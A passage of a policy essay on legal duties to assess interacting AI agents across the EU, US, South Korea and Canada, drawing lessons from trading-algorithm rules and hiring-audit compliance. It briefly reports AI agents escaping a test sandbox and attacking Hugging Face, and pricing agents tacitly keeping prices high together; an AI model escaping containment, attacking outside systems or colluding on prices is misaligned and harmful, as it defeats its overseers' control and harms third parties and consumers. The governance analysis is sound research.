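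### A system with several providers

The Act works reasonably well for the agents inside the council's recruitment system. The software company is responsible for the whole system, even though it did not build the parts. Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with each supplier on the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. Once the high-risk rules apply, a supplier that fails to cooperate can also face the €15 million or 3% fine, which the July amendment extended to this duty.

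The duty to cooperate has gaps. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model, so the duty does not cover many of the tools that agents find in public directories. When a company turns someone else's ordinary agent into a high-risk system, the original provider must normally hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow testing. The provider can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that its agent is not to be changed into a high-risk system.

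The Act covers much less once the candidates have agents too. Suppose job-seekers' agents find out which phrases the council's ranking agent scores highly and rewrite applications to match. Candidates without an agent then rank lower, even though every agent is working as intended. The job-seekers' agents are not high-risk, because they don't select anyone, so their providers don't have to do a risk assessment. These providers also have no contract with the software company, because their agents deal with its system from outside and are not part of it.

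Under Article 9 of the Act, the software company could be expected to foresee the problem. Nugteren argues that companies will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as agents from different providers meet more often. But no provider can test its agent with every other agent it might meet, and Nugteren accepts that the Act does not make clear what compliance would involve. The draft classification guidelines do not help, because agents under separate control share no single high-risk purpose.

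The council's impact assessment might identify the harm to candidates without agents, but it would cover only the council's own use. If a hundred employers use similar ranking agents and each records a minor disadvantage, nobody has to assess the combined effect on someone who applies to all of them.

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, comes closer to a duty to assess a whole marketplace. The largest platforms, including Amazon's store, must assess systemic risks every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Under the July amendment, that assessment is the starting point for AI built into such platforms. A regulator might be able to use the assessment duty to ask how sellers' pricing agents affect consumers, because consumer protection is among the rights the assessment covers. This would be a new use of the law, and it would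 not apply to smaller marketplaces or to agents that meet on the open internet.

Nugteren suggests leaving cartel-like behaviour to competition law. That law is a poor substitute for assessment because authorities usually act after the harm has occurred and normally have to show some agreement or coordination between companies. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the agents kept prices high while communicating only through the prices themselves.

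In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that the Act was not written with agents in mind and find gaps in how it handles performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, although companies already combine agents from several providers.

### Reporting an incident that nobody caused alone

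Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In September 2025, the European Commission invited comments on draft guidance for this reporting (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the draft for neglecting incidents that involve several agents.

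Under the legal definition, which the European Commission's draft guidance (2025) repeats, a serious incident can result "directly or indirectly" from an incident or malfunction in an AI system. That could include a mistake that passes through four agents before it hurts someone. The reporting duty is a bigger obstacle than the definition because it falls on the provider of a particular system, who has to notice a link between that system and the harm.

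Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent and a supplier's delivery agent each work as designed, but together delay an urgent medicine. The hospital's logs show a late delivery and the supplier's logs show an order marked as routine, so the providers may not realise that their agents contributed. Nugteren cites research by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and remained unsure about 15% to 30% of them. Newer models may do better, but these researchers had complete logs, while the hospital and its supplier would each have only their own.

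The reports may also go to different authorities. Nugteren notes that the provider of a general-purpose model reports to the AI Office, while the provider of a high-risk system built on it reports to a national authority. The July amendment partly fixes this. If one company develops both the model and the system, its high-risk incident reports now generally go to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. Reports from companies that use someone else's model can still go to a different authority, and nobody is required to combine reports from two companies whose agents interacted. The draft guidance also doesn't give researchers or users a way to report patterns they see from outside.

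The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines that change any of this. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that gives the new deadlines. Sources also differ on when the duty begins. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, which the amendment did not change, while Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 and August 2028. The later dates make more sense in practice, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then.

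### American law

The United States has no general federal duty to assess AI before deployment, but an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and complete an impact assessment before using it. Agencies must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum requirements, though senior officials can grant waivers.

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. Its strictest duties cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Before they deploy a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and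 disclose whether outside evaluators took part. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also covers internal use, which few other laws do. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the high threshold excludes most of the harms described so far. A fleet of pricing agents, for example, could cost consumers a great deal without coming near it. The law also places no duties on a company that only deploys someone else's model.

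New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, and amendments made after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 brought the two closer. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Colorado went in the opposite direction, dropping a general duty to carry out impact assessments. Its 2024 law would have required deployers to carry out an assessment every year if they used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. That duty came closer than California's or New York's rules to covering ordinary business agents. Legislators delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one that is due to take effect in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions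 and giving them a way to challenge the results.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override since.

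### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as healthcare and hiring, must have a risk management plan and human oversight. They are also expected, though not required, to assess the impact on people's rights, and public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed this way. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

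Canada has no equivalent for private companies, because its proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. The Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire, still applies to federal departments when they use automated systems to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. A department has to update its answers if the system's function or scope changes. The questionnaire treats each system as a single project with one responsible department, so it could cover a group of agents inside one ministry much better than a ministry's agent that negotiates with a citizen's agent.

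### The duties compared

| Law | Who must assess | When | Interaction between agents | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 43 | Providers of high-risk systems | Before sale or use, then continuously, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly | Usually the provider first, then public authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use, from December 2027 | Not mentioned | National authority receives the results | Mostly left to national law |
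| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Throughout the model's life, since August 2025 | In the Code of Practice, one model at a time | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Before a new model's release, with regular summaries on internal use | Not mentioned | State emergency office receives reports, attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
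| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From January 2027 | Not mentioned | New state office, attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Colorado | No general duty under the 2026 law | – | – | – | – |
| US federal memorandum | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Before use | Not mentioned | The agency and the budget office | Agency must stop using the system |
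| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest models; others encouraged | Throughout the model's life, since January 2026 | Not mentioned | Science ministry | Up to 30 million won |
| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Before launch and after changes | Not mentioned | Treasury Board and, through publication, the public | No fine |

A good assessment under any of these laws would include interaction where it could cause the kind of harm the law covers, even if the law does not mention interaction. An assessor who leaves it out is less likely to break a specific rule than if the law mentioned it.

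### Guidance without legal force

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make named people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. According to Nugteren, it warns that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. The framework also recommends testing agents both together and separately. An organisation can follow this advice for its own agents, but the framework cannot require a counterparty to take part in the tests.

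In spring 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks, giving each agent as little access as possible and expanding use gradually. It also warns that failures can spread through connected agents. Because the guidance is about security, it would help the purchasing company contain a compromised agent but not assess how the company's bargaining affects small suppliers.

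The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on technical standards that could eventually make assessment easier. Its voluntary 2023 risk management framework predates most current agents. In 2025 it proposed security controls for AI, with separate sets for single-agent and multi-agent systems, and in February 2026 it launched an initiative on agent standards. Part of NIST's work concerns how an agent can prove its identity and permissions. A company could then at least find out whose agent it was dealing with, which it would need to know before asking for that agent's assessment.

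## How should a duty to assess be designed?

A law that requires assessments has to specify when the duty begins, who bears it, who checks the work, whether a system needs approval, what becomes public and when the assessment must be repeated. Financial regulators have faced the same choices with trading algorithms, which belong to competing firms and react to each other in milliseconds. They chose testing before launch, automatic limits on each firm's orders and halts for the whole market. That combination is probably a better starting point for most AI agents than licensing every system, but it relies on an exchange that every order passes through, and the open internet has no equivalent.

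### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. In a joint report that September, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission gave a central role to one mutual fund company, which was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

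High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then rapidly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its sales target would be 1,800. If this reselling doubled the volume, the target would rise to 3,600, even though no new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, these traders dealt in more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

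A test of the selling program alone would have shown it keeping to its 9% target. Researchers still disagree about how much the program mattered. American authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing large orders he meant to cancel. An assessment that assumed honest counterparties would not have accounted for trading like his.

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost over $460 million in 2012 for a simpler reason. It had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. The software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. On 1 August, that server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software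 from the seven correct servers, which made the problem worse.

### How regulators responded

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through them. Each broker must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it exceeds a preset credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. The broker must review these controls every year and its chief executive must certify them, but the rule doesn't require anyone to approve the customer's algorithm.

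Knight failed while this rule was in force. The SEC found that the account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that Knight had not linked the account to automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure. An assessor would have found the limit in the documents but would have needed a test to discover that it did not stop anything.

The European Union has had more detailed rules since January 2018. Trading firms must test an algorithm before using it and before any substantial update, in an environment separate from the live market. They must launch the algorithm within preset limits, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and review their systems every year. Exchanges must provide a testing environment, require members to certify that they have tested, and be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. Firms must tell regulators that they trade by algorithm,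 but they do not need approval for each algorithm.

These controls can be worth having even when they partly fail. Britain had kept similar rules when, in May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices across Europe briefly fell.

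Some of this carries over to AI agents, mostly where somebody runs the place in which they meet:

| Trading rule | Agents on one marketplace | Agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Block oversized orders before they leave | Works for spending, less well for messages or deleted files | A deployer can do this for its own agent |
| Test at the exchange | The marketplace could provide a sandbox | Nobody has to provide one |
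| Halt the whole market | The marketplace could pause all deals | Nobody can |
| Cancel mistaken trades | Possible if the marketplace's terms allow it | Usually needs the other side's consent or a court |

Trading algorithms are also much easier to limit than AI agents. An order has a price and a quantity, so a simple program can reject a bad one, but no equally simple program can tell that the word "stable" in one agent's message will mislead the next agent. Even in trading, the EU rules do not make firms test with their competitors' real algorithms. Exchanges rely on trading halts to deal with failures that appear only when everyone's algorithms run together.

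### Two proposals from 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the most advanced development. He opposes a general pause. In *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), the technology writer Parekh explains that the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The speed limit would make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

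The other proposal is a memo by the Cooperative AI Foundation, based on a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* lists five areas for action:

- identify agents and the people accountable for them;
- evaluate how agents behave when they interact;
- monitor them continuously, with automatic containment;
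- report incidents before they spread;
- encourage responsible behaviour through liability, insurance and purchasing standards.

The proposals deal with different dangers. Amodei's plan could stop a company from training a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it would not cover the pricing agents of two shoe shops. The memo's measures would cover those agents if somebody ran the sandboxes and the monitoring. The memo came out of a workshop of 40 experts. When the organisers announced a follow-up seminar, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), they were still asking who should do what. A government could adopt both without contradiction, but Amodei's is closer to a draft law because it names who has the duty and who can stop them.

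### What should trigger the duty?

Market release is the simplest trigger for the duty to assess, because it has a date and by then there is a finished product to test. But harm can start earlier, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

A release-based law such as the EU's AI Act is awkward to apply in such a case. In September 2026 the European Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is "product legislation" and uses concepts such as placing a product on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

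The text supports both readings. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and Article 2 exempts testing before that point. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an agent's accidental escape from a sandbox does not fit that definition well.

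The Commission's reading is therefore fairly convincing for a company that already sells advanced models in Europe, and weaker for one that has released nothing there. The AI Office's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled also achieves little while the model is still being tested and nobody can buy it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and switched to another. He would prefer regulators to specify safeguards, which could include limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the Office lacks resources, expertise and political backing.

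A new law could avoid the dispute by naming internal use and testing as triggers. Amodei's plan, for example, requires an assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. At the start of training there is no model to test, so that assessment has to rely on a forecast. The requirement also can't sensibly extend to every company, because a developer may try dozens of versions of an agent in a week.

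For ordinary agents, a better trigger would be the ability to affect anything outside the team that built the agent, such as a customer's money, a production database or the public internet. Tests would be exempt only after someone had checked that they were isolated, since after Anthropic's incidents a developer's belief should not be enough.

Lawmakers also need a threshold, or the duty would cover even simple tools such as calendar assistants. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules that would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). These figures are easy to check, but they would not cover a company that builds a purchasing agent on someone else's model.

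The number of agents is a poor threshold too. Five agents that proofread each other's reports are less dangerous than one that can spend money on a marketplace, and in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, two pricing agents were enough to keep prices high. A developer could also avoid the rule by merging several agents into one. Autonomy is more relevant, but a company can make an agent look supervised by having an employee approve its actions without properly reviewing them.

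Reach is harder to disguise, so a law might require a full assessment if an agent can commit more than €10,000 without a person's approval, change the records of more than 10,000 people, or handle more than 5% of a marketplace's sales. The sales threshold would catch a system that becomes harmful only when a large seller uses it everywhere instead of in one shop. These figures are examples, and a regulator would need data to set the actual thresholds.

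### Who should bear it?

When one organisation runs all the agents, it should assess them, even if it bought the parts elsewhere. In the federated tier described by Reid and colleagues, the duty should be split between the companies and the marketplace. Each company should assess its own agent because only the company knows the agent's goals and limits. The marketplace should assess how the agents behave together because it can see all their dealings, test them together in a sandbox and pause trading. The Market Access Rule similarly makes brokers responsible for orders that their customers' algorithms generate.

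A marketplace can have a conflict of interest when it assesses the agents that trade on it. If it takes a percentage of each sale, it may earn more when agents keep prices high, so it has little reason to look for tacit collusion. A regulator would have to check this part of the marketplace's assessment or carry it out itself.

The open internet has no operator to carry out the joint part of the duty. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares agents to ships, which cross waters that no single authority runs. Ships follow common rules for avoiding collisions and broadcast their positions. Similarly, a law could require each deployer to prove that its agent follows a few rules of conduct, such as confirming the terms before a binding purchase, without having to predict every encounter. However, ships that evade sanctions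 switch off their transmitters, and some deployers could likewise evade the rules for agents.

### Who should check the work?

A company knows its own system best and can assess it most cheaply. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, believes safety is up to developers and described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, because a few companies competing for customers and investors have strong reasons to cut corners.

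Experts mostly favoured outside checks when Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 of them about 27 possible measures. The researchers asked about four kinds of risk, so each measure has a range:

| Measure | Share who agreed it would effectively reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
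| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how the company tests | 63–83% |
| Limits set by a third party that force a halt | 51–78% |

The survey collected these opinions before most companies used agents, and they concern single general-purpose models. Only 7.9% of the respondents worked in industry. Respondents were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. The high scores for risk assessment are therefore evidence that experts support good assessments, but they don't show how often a legal duty would produce them.

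Outside assessors can be private firms or government officials. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed American framework that assumed a new industry of private assessors, and pointed out that with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent. That argument is sound for five companies, but with 50,000 deployers, private assessors would have to do many of the checks. They would be more independent if a regulator assigned them and set their fees, because a company that chooses its own assessor can avoid strict ones.

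Amodei would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies and give them "employee-like access". In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) compares this to bank supervision, where examiners work on site. An embedded evaluator could notice that a written limit doesn't actually block anything, as happened at Knight. The cost is justified for a frontier developer or a very large marketplace. Long postings can make examiners sympathetic to the people they work beside, so regulators should rotate them.

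### Approval or notice?

A notice rule lets a company deploy its system once it has filed an assessment, while an approval rule makes it wait for permission. Notice is quicker and lets a regulator concentrate on suspicious cases, but the harm may have happened before the regulator acts.

Amodei wants government to be able to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on AI capabilities, but according to Parekh they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

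The legal scholar Mingdong He argues against most licensing. His paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026), separates rules that prohibit conduct ("floors") from rules that license people to act ("ceilings"). The AI Act's bans are floors and its conformity assessments are ceilings. He uses the approval of medicines to identify where ceilings are justified, and concludes that they are not justified for frontier AI research.

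The comparison with medicines is also useful for ordinary agents. A drug does not change after approval, so a trial remains informative for years. A purchasing agent may change every month and its counterparties every day, so its approval would soon be out of date. But He's conclusion looks wrong for one class of system, those whose first failure could be irreversible, because punishing the conduct afterwards would come too late. Cohen and colleagues make this point about highly capable planning agents.

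A developer may have to submit a model for testing without needing approval to release it. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, a federal body called CAISI had to evaluate models before release, but it could not block them, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's strength therefore depended on CAISI's staffing. Suppose an agency has 50 examiners who each finish four reviews a year. It can review 200 systems a year, which is enough if five developers each release six models. But if 10,000 sellers on one marketplace each update an agent every month, there are 120,000 versions to review each year.

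Merger control offers a compromise. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to look more closely. A similar rule could cover agents with very wide reach. The most dangerous systems should not be deployed without explicit approval, even if the waiting period ends without a decision. The rest could go ahead at that point, since a missed deadline would do much less harm in their case than a permanent queue.

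### What should become public?

Publication lets outsiders find errors that the company and its assessor missed. It also helps attackers, exposes bargaining strategies and may lead lawyers to remove informative details. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills and international rules for frontier models, finds that these bills and rules commonly require developers to publish their safety protocols, often in redacted form. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular reports on a developer's overall risk.

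Companies whose agents will deal with a multi-agent system also need information about it. They need to know whether the agent treats "accepted" as binding, how long it waits for an answer, whether a person can cancel its orders and whom to call at night, but not its prompts or spending limit. A law could require a short public sheet with these facts, a public summary of the main risks, and a full assessment for the regulator. The sheet would probably prevent more accidents than the summary, because a counterparty's software could read it before making an offer.

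Incident reports need a similar split. Parekh describes Amodei's plan as requiring companies to disclose serious incidents but share sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators.

### When should it be repeated?

Reassessment at fixed intervals is easy to enforce but may leave a new danger unexamined for months. Requiring it after every substantial change catches dangers faster, but companies will argue that their changes are not substantial. The EU's trading rules require both new tests before a substantial update and a yearly review.

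A duty to assess AI agents needs a third kind of trigger, for changes in the agents' surroundings. The purchasing company chose to reopen its assessment if many more of its suppliers began to use agents. A law could require marketplaces and deployers to reassess when the share of participants using agents passes a set level, and after a serious incident in a similar system elsewhere.

A company could do a full assessment only when its system gains a new power, such as permission to sign contracts, or moves to a new setting, and rerun just its standard tests after smaller updates. To stop companies from avoiding a full assessment by splitting a large change into small ones, the law should require each version to be compared with the last fully assessed version rather than the previous one.

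### Assessments that turn into paperwork

Even a well-designed duty to assess can produce little except documents. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued that these assessments need a company's good faith, because the company knows the system and makes the early design choices. Companies also tend to turn legal duties into routines that protect them from liability. He still supported assessments, partly because even imperfect ones leave records that regulators can learn from.

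Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is something measurable that an assessor chooses to stand for a harm, and that this choice can miss what people actually suffer. For example, the purchasing company could report that suppliers reply faster on average, when this is partly because small firms without agents have stopped getting orders.

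Amodei also argued, in an earlier essay, that a law written in 2023 or 2024 was likely to create low-value compliance work, because nobody knew then exactly what form AI's risks would take or how to test for them. That is a fair concern about multi-agent systems now, since several parts of the assessment have no established method. It favours a duty that requires results over one that prescribes forms.

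Some design choices make an empty assessment harder to write. The company should have to state before testing which result would stop the launch. People outside the company, including some whom the system affects, should help choose the measures. An outside tester should rerun a random sample of the tests and choose the faults used in them. Anyone who signs a statement that turns out to be false should face a personal penalty.

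The most useful requirement may be for companies to make a prediction that the regulator can check later. The purchasing company expected about one unauthorised purchase every three years. If that estimate were right, the chance of four or more in the first year would be about 1 in 2,500, so if four happen, the estimate was almost certainly wrong. A regulator with predictions from hundreds of companies could learn which assessors and methods to trust. Companies would respond by predicting more failures than they expect, but they would have to defend launching a system with such a poor forecast.

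These measures make a careless assessment easier to recognise, but they do not remove the problem Selbst identified, because the company still builds the system and decides where outsiders look first.

### Large firms and small deployers

Critics charge that such rules protect the companies that can afford them. One critic cites evidence that the cost of complying with the EU's data protection law falls steadily as firms get larger. AI rules would also weigh more heavily on small firms. At the Commission's estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, a firm with a turnover of €500,000 would spend about 5% to 8% of it on one system, while a firm with a turnover of €500 million would spend less than 0.01%. Karpf also questions motive, noting that Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown while his company led the race and prepared to sell shares.

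Supporters answer that the frontier proposals exempt small companies, as Anthropic's does through revenue and spending thresholds. Amodei's November plan also gives up two things that a company seeking protection would normally want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes with approval Amodei's statements that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that following the law should not shield AI companies from liability. Amodei's position on state laws has changed somewhat, since Anthropic's own framework would have let a federal law displace state rules on the safety functions it covered.

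The reply is convincing for a small business that only uses a model. It is less convincing for a rival to Anthropic that is about to cross the threshold, because that company would suddenly need evaluators and auditors that Anthropic already has. Phasing in the duties over a range of revenue would make the change more gradual. Exempting companies by size is also risky, because a small company's agent can do as much damage as a large company's if it has the same permissions.

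Small deployers would be better off with a cheaper assessment than with none. If 2,000 sellers on a marketplace used 20 agent products between them, separate assessments at €23,850 per seller would cost €47.7 million. If the marketplace instead tested each product once, at €200,000 per product, the total would be €4 million, or €2,000 per seller. Each seller would then only have to check its own settings, such as spending limits and who can stop the agent.

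Shared testing, however, would concentrate sellers in the few products that had passed, and copies of one agent share blind spots and may keep prices high together. The marketplace would therefore have to test each product against itself as well as against the other 19, for a total of 210 pairings, and it should record how many sellers use each product.

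## Do organisations carry out required assessments, and do the results change what they deploy?

No law clearly requires anyone to assess interacting agents from different organisations, so nobody has measured compliance with such a duty. The closest evidence comes from older requirements to assess a single tool. Few of those assessments are published, and regulators rarely check. EU rules for developers of the most advanced models became enforceable only in August 2026. By early December, the European Commission had not fined any of these developers or announced any breach under those rules.

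An organisation that has published no assessment may have broken the law or lawfully avoided the duty. Other organisations assess poorly, or assess well but then fail to report later problems. Each of these failures needs a different remedy, and outsiders often can't tell which one has occurred.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely on certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

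For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The true compliance rate could be much higher, because the law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets that test only if its score is the sole factor, counts for more than any other, or overrides the rest. If two employers buy the same ranking tool, one might interview whoever comes in the top 20, while the other shows recruiters the ranking next to each CV and lets them ignore it. Only the first clearly needs an audit, but an applicant can't tell which way an employer uses the tool.

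Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit. Among employers that the law covers, the share that had published one could be anywhere from 4.6%, if all 391 used covered software, to 100%, if only those 18 did. The true figure is unclear because each employer decides for itself whether it is covered and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. Lucas Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

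Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may be that fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have dropped the software or decided that the law didn't apply, leaving no audit to find.

The city could have settled some of these doubts by investigating, but it did little. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found 17 potential breaches, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Because the breaches were only potential and the 32 companies may not be typical, the figures don't give a citywide rate, but they are good evidence that the department was missing many problems.

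The New York State comptroller found enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department enforcing it relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring software in two years. Few complaints are to be expected because applicants often don't know that software has screened them, as the comptroller's office noted in a statement reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department also reviewed the bias audits poorly and accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

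An employer can also comply with the law through a weak audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also leave some periods out of the historical data if it discloses the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits done under the law and found problems with the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the measures of bias. Their firm sells software for such audits, so it has an interest in finding faults, but anyone can check the gaps in the rules by reading them.

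### Privacy assessments and Canada's questionnaire

Data protection impact assessments are harder to count because organisations can keep them private, but some individual cases are public. In July 2020 the British government admitted that it had launched England's Covid-19 contact-tracing programme without the assessment that the law required. Snap assessed its chatbot, My AI, before launching it in 2023, but that October the Information Commissioner's Office provisionally found that the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children. The chatbot stayed available throughout the investigation, which the regulator closed in May 2024 after Snap wrote a more thorough assessment.

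Canada's federal departments have to publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments, which makes gaps easier to see. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University found that the federal government had used AI in nearly 300 projects but had published fewer than 20 assessments. Most of the projects without one probably didn't break the rule, since it covers only systems that help make decisions about people, and some projects were experiments or predated it. As in New York, outsiders couldn't work out how many assessments there should have been.

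A register of every system would solve much of this problem if it included the reason any system had no assessment. Canada took a step in that direction in November 2025 by publishing a list of more than 400 federal AI systems. But a register that relies on agencies' reports will omit any system they don't report. City & State (2026) describes a state audit that criticised New York City for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use.

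### Codes and safety frameworks

Most leading Western developers signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was among the original signatories. These choices were lawful, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way.

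Meta did join a later American agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists it as a signatory with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The accord commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

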